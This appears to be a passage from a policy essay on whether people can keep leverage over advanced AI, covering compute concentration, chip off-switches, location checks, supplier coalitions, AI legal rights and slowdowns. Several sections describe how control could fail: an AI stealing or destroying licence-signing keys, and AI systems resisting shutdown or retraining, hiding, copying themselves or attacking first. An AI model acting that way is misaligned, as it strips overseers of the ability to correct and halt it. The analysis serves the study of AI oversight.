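Workers get half of all income when machines have 100 units, 10% at 900 units, and 1% at 9,900. Total wages don't fall, but all the growth goes to the owners of computing power.

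Restrepo uses estimates that matching one human brain takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ for eight billion people. The world's AI chips could perform roughly 2 × 10²² operations a second at the end of 2025, so their combined capacity would have to grow 400- to 400,000-fold to match everyone. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, that would take 5 to 11 years. This is a very rough guide, since AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain does, and the growth may not last.

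Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always set up an economy of their own without it. That argument fails if the workers need land or energy that the AI economy has already bought up. Restrepo thinks the effect would be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and land, and because people own these resources too.

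The model looks reassuring for owners, but it assumes competitive markets in which whoever owns a resource receives its income. Nobody in the model can steal a data centre, ignore a court or take a company away from its shareholders. The model implies that AI would do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and Restrepo's examples of such work include national security and policing. The owners' right to their income would then depend partly on AI systems continuing to enforce it.

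A related view is that the law will protect people. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether both live under the same laws. Robots that rely on property and contracts to deal with one another would have a reason to respect human property too, since ignoring one group's rights might make everyone's less secure. Many wealthy people already live comfortably off work they don't do or understand.

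Human owners' property rights could well last a long time, because legal systems are useful and hard to replace. But societies have often taken property from one group while protecting everyone else's. Chile's courts still protected ordinary property after the state took over Anaconda's mines. An AI population with enough influence over lawmakers could similarly keep contract law while raising taxes on human-owned land.

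Restrepo assumes that property rights will be enforced, as most economic models do. Hanson gives a reason for enforcement to continue, which is that the stronger party benefits from reliable rules. Neither view requires owners to be able to defend their property themselves, or shows that they could.

### Which people hold the leverage?

Even if owners keep both their property and their power to refuse, most people own very little of what AI runs on. Mohseni's Proposition 8 implies that dependence on people protects only those who control a chokepoint. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and two of them, Google and Meta, held around a third of the total at the end of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg held most of the shareholder votes at Meta in 2025, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held most of those at Google's parent company, so these three people could outvote all the other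 shareholders in the two companies.

Although OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, their share of what is in use may grow quickly. Dwarkesh's *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview from August 2026, contains forecasts by Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Measure | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working AI compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2025 | 15–20% | Epoch AI |
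| New AI compute going to the two | 2026 | About 30% | Dwarkesh |
| New AI compute going to the two | 2027 (forecast) | 40–50% | Dwarkesh |
| All usable AI compute controlled by the two | End of 2028 (forecast) | More than half | Dwarkesh |

Epoch AI is more cautious but describes a similar possibility. If the two companies together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. This illustrates how fast a lead can grow, but both companies would run into limits before then. Investment in AI can't keep accelerating unless the economy grows much faster.

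Dylan Patel's forecast relies on the two companies outbidding everyone else. Renting a megawatt of AI computing power costs $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Patel thinks the two would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute. Even at that price, Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell them that much compute. Governments could also keep the two companies from releasing their best models, which would reduce what they could pay.

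In principle, the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic can cut them off. But the more the two pay, the more money the chip owner loses by doing so. Suppose Anthropic pays $40 million a year per megawatt and the next-highest bidder would pay $15 million. Cutting Anthropic off from a one-gigawatt site would cost the owner $25 billion a year. An owner might still do it to comply with the law, but probably not because of a vague worry about what the AI was doing. Anthropic has already agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power from xAI, one of its competitors.

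People outside these companies could lose access to computing power as its price rises, and universities, small developers and poorer countries would be among the first. Dylan Patel argues that customers currently gain more from AI than the companies that make it, which gives many businesses a share in the benefits. But the leading companies might sell less of their AI if they could earn more by using it for their own research.

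The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that the number of AI workers a leading company can run is growing about tenfold a year. On that trend, a company with the equivalent of 10 million workers in 2026 would have a billion in 2028. A company that needs a million human employees has to take some notice of their objections because they can resign, strike or talk to a journalist, but a billion copies of a model might do none of those things.

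Most people would still have their votes, and a government can inspect two companies more easily than two thousand. But the government would probably be a customer of both. The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because it had three other suppliers. If only two companies could do the government's work, a government that broke with both would have no other supplier.

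## What could make the leverage last longer?

Foreign firms protected their bargaining power in several ways. Imperial Oil built its tar sands project in stages, the Western oil companies jointly refused to handle Iran's oil, and investors relied on treaties that bound the host state in advance. Each method has a counterpart among the proposals for AI. In Mohseni's model, people's leverage comes from AI's need for what they supply and from the losses they could impose on it. A measure that increases neither that need nor those losses may still give people more time.

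### Chips that need renewed permission

A firm that invests in stages keeps leverage because it can withhold the next payment. Chip suppliers can likewise withhold next year's chips, but chips already sold keep working for years. Some engineers therefore want chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design in which each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential function such as addition or data routing. When the chip is turned on, a block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, perhaps a regulator, who signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation.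 At zero it stops, and the chip starts to produce errors. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because each one fits a single random number.

The chip stops when no licence arrives, so an owner can't keep it running by shielding it from an "off" signal. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. To unlock the chip, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

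With this design, supply control would work almost as fast as site control. If licences lasted a week, refusing to renew them would stop every chip within a week, including chips that nobody could find. That would preserve people's ability to disrupt an AI system, but it would not make their work harder to replace, and AI systems that could make their own chips would leave the blocks out.

Nobody has built such a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 proposed mechanisms and puts off-switches among those that still need research. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely. The total of five and a half to eight years is uncomfortably close to Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI.

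The controls might spread faster than that. If AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip had security blocks, those chips would provide 70% of the compute after one year and 91% after two. But most of the chips made before the change would still be running without controls.

A software update could add licences to some existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this is very unlikely to be secure against a state, although security cameras and other ways to reveal tampering might help.

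The signing key would be an attractive target. Destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips, and anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. An AI system able to break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's models did in 2026, might be able to do either. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign.

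The hardest objection to answer is that customers may refuse to buy chips that can be shut down remotely. In 2025 China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A buyer who believes that a foreign government can switch off its chips has a reason to choose Huawei's, even if they are slower, so strengthening the switch could reduce the share of the world's chips it controls.

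### Checking where chips are

Checking a chip's location is much easier than stopping it remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 750 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in under about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler who delayed the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. Satellite positioning would work less well, because the signals don't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

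CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compared several methods and found that only this method and physical inspections were good enough. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that they simulated more than 10 million scenarios and inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than signals did. CSET still warns that signals have serious shortcomings and recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

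One weakness is that a chip proves its identity with a key stored inside it. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Malaysia to answer location checks for a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny physical differences instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

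Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Members want to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A House committee's version from March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a way to show whether smugglers had diverted them. The department could choose signals or settle for periodic audits. Rehman (2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) points out that the owner of smuggled chips could prepare for an audit it knew was coming.

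The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

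Nvidia has also said that it wants no kill switches or back doors in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids them. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Either way, the bill would help investigators find smuggled chips but would not stop the chips from working.

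Location checks would therefore mainly help governments deal with companies and with one another. They would help against a dangerous AI system only indirectly, by helping officials find the data centre they need to cut off.

### Acting together

Mohseni's result on interchangeable suppliers implies that companies able to fill the same role in the chip supply chain have leverage only if they act together.

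In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The states where companies make the most advanced chips would restrict who could have them and could require built-in controls, such as a lock that prevents a very large training run until several parties approve it.

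If chips needed licences, the members would have to decide how many governments must sign each one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) mentions a version in which any one government's signature is enough, and other versions require a majority or all of them. With seven governments, the choice would work out like this:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Stolen keys needed to keep them running |
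|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |

If a licence needs only one signature, no government can abuse the off switch alone, but one careless or hostile government can keep a dangerous system running. If all seven members must sign, thieves would find it very hard to forge a licence, but any member could shut down everyone's AI in a trade dispute. Requiring a majority is a compromise. Ansari calls shared approval of training runs speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a member doesn't answer.

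Weaker countries might find shared control attractive because it would give them a lasting say over AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a country with a strong army but weak AI might otherwise be tempted to use its army before it fell too far behind. Countries that can make their own chips could still leave the arrangement by making chips without controls, but this would take time, and the others could respond.

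Suppliers also have a reason to cheat. Suppose *n* suppliers share equally in a benefit worth 1 a year as long as they all refuse a customer who won't accept their terms. One that breaks ranks gets the whole 1 this year, but the agreement then collapses and nobody gets anything afterwards. Each supplier keeps to the agreement only if

(1 ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1,

where δ is again the value today of 1 received next year. Three suppliers, such as the makers of high-bandwidth memory, can hold together if next year's money is worth at least 67% of this year's. Ten need it to be worth at least 90%. This assumes that they notice cheating and that the customer will always need them. If they expected AI systems to start making their own chips by a known date, each would have a reason to sell before the others did.

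Agreement should be easier than this arithmetic suggests because governments care about safety as well as money, but diplomacy made little progress in 2026. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Any agreement to control chips would need the United States, whose export laws cover Nvidia, and Google, a major owner of AI compute. Two weeks after the signing, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year.

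Joint control would stop suppliers from competing with each other until they lose the leverage that AI's need for chips gives them, though it wouldn't make that need last longer. If the members also controlled licences, they could impose a large penalty. But members able to deny chips to a dangerous AI system could also deny them to a poor country or a commercial rival. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute. Requiring many signatures reduces this risk within the group but doesn't protect countries outside it.

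### Contracts with AI systems

An investor who fears that a state will change its mind can try to bind it by treaty before building. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose binding people and AI systems to each other through ordinary private law. Under this proposal, AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue those who wronged them, as companies can.

They start from the present legal position, in which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Some invented payoffs show how it works, with people's payoff first in each pair:

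| | AI side stays peaceful | AI side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI side stays peaceful, people get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI side attacks, people get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. The AI side faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help much, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to fear. A promise not to shut AI systems down would be hard to believe, since people could break it later. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue.

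Small contracts avoid this problem because courts can enforce them. People might give an AI system some computing time for its own purposes in return for a cancer drug. Both would gain, and they could trade again the next day. If all this future trade is worth 4 to each side, peace is worth 7 to each, more than the 5 from a surprise attack.

Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If either side expects the other to attack, it does better to attack too, because it gets a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Each side must therefore expect the other to choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by giving everyone the same expectations about what the others will do.

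In this example, peace lasts only while trade is worth more than 2 to each side. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of roughly human ability, though they allow for a wide range. They write that much more powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and might have nothing to fear from a fight. They expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for a long time, but this argument faces the same objections as Noah Smith's version.

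Legal rights for AI systems could even speed up the loss of this leverage. An AI system that can earn and own money can buy chips, robots and electricity, and people will sell them because it is profitable. Each sale might leave both parties better off while making AI systems as a whole less dependent on people.

Mohseni recommends setting up binding commitments while people can still halt the development of more independent AI, because the AI side would have more bargaining power over any terms agreed later. This makes good use of AI's need for people but doesn't prolong it. Even terms agreed early would have to hold against systems that might one day be clever enough to get around them.

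### A slower transition

If people can't stop their leverage from declining, they can try to slow the decline. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that competition between companies could make the risks worse.

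In November, Amodei (2026) set out more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and for evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that these evaluators would have much the same access as employees. Under the proposals, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

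Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build. A 75-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 40% if all work on the next model stopped in the meantime. The real effect would be smaller, because companies could continue that work using older models.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped training, so a delay of weeks at one company can have little effect on when somebody builds a dangerous model.

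*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely American slowdown would have to end too soon. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

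Another objection is about who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow might also strengthen those companies' position.

Slowing AI research gives people more time but doesn't directly preserve their control of chips or power. Their leverage depends partly on how soon machines can run power stations and fabs, and Samsung could go on automating its fabs even if nobody trained a more capable model. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is.

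The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it. A delay of several years could allow most of the world's chips to have a built-in control, but two or three days would make no difference because such a control may take eight years to introduce.

### Preparing to shut AI down

People can also make their leverage last longer by preparing to use the switches they already have. RAND, an American research organisation, published two works on this in 2025. One of them, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treats the problem as one of emergency planning, in which governments and companies would agree in advance how to recognise a loss of control, whom to alert and how to contain the system.

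Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* considers what people could do if a hostile system had already spread around the world. The options include shutting down the internet, exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the system down. All of them could do enormous harm and might still fail, so there is a strong argument for acting while the system is still on machines that people can identify.

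Planning for a shutdown should include planning to live without the AI. In the earlier example, an owner had no reason to resist a demand that would do 20 units of harm if a shutdown would do 60. If hospitals, banks and power companies practised working without AI and cut that loss to 15, the threat of a shutdown would become credible again. Keeping staff who can do the work without AI is expensive, but switching to another model, as the Pentagon did, would not help if every available model had the same fault.

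Better preparation also gives officials more power over everyone who relies on AI, including people who have done nothing wrong. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI system attacks partly because it expects to be shut down. A faster and more reliable off-switch could therefore give a system whose goals conflict with people's goals more reason to hide, copy itself elsewhere or act first. People could reduce that danger by making clear when they would use the switch and ensuring that well-behaved systems have something to lose. But systems would have to believe them, and people would have to know which systems were behaving well.
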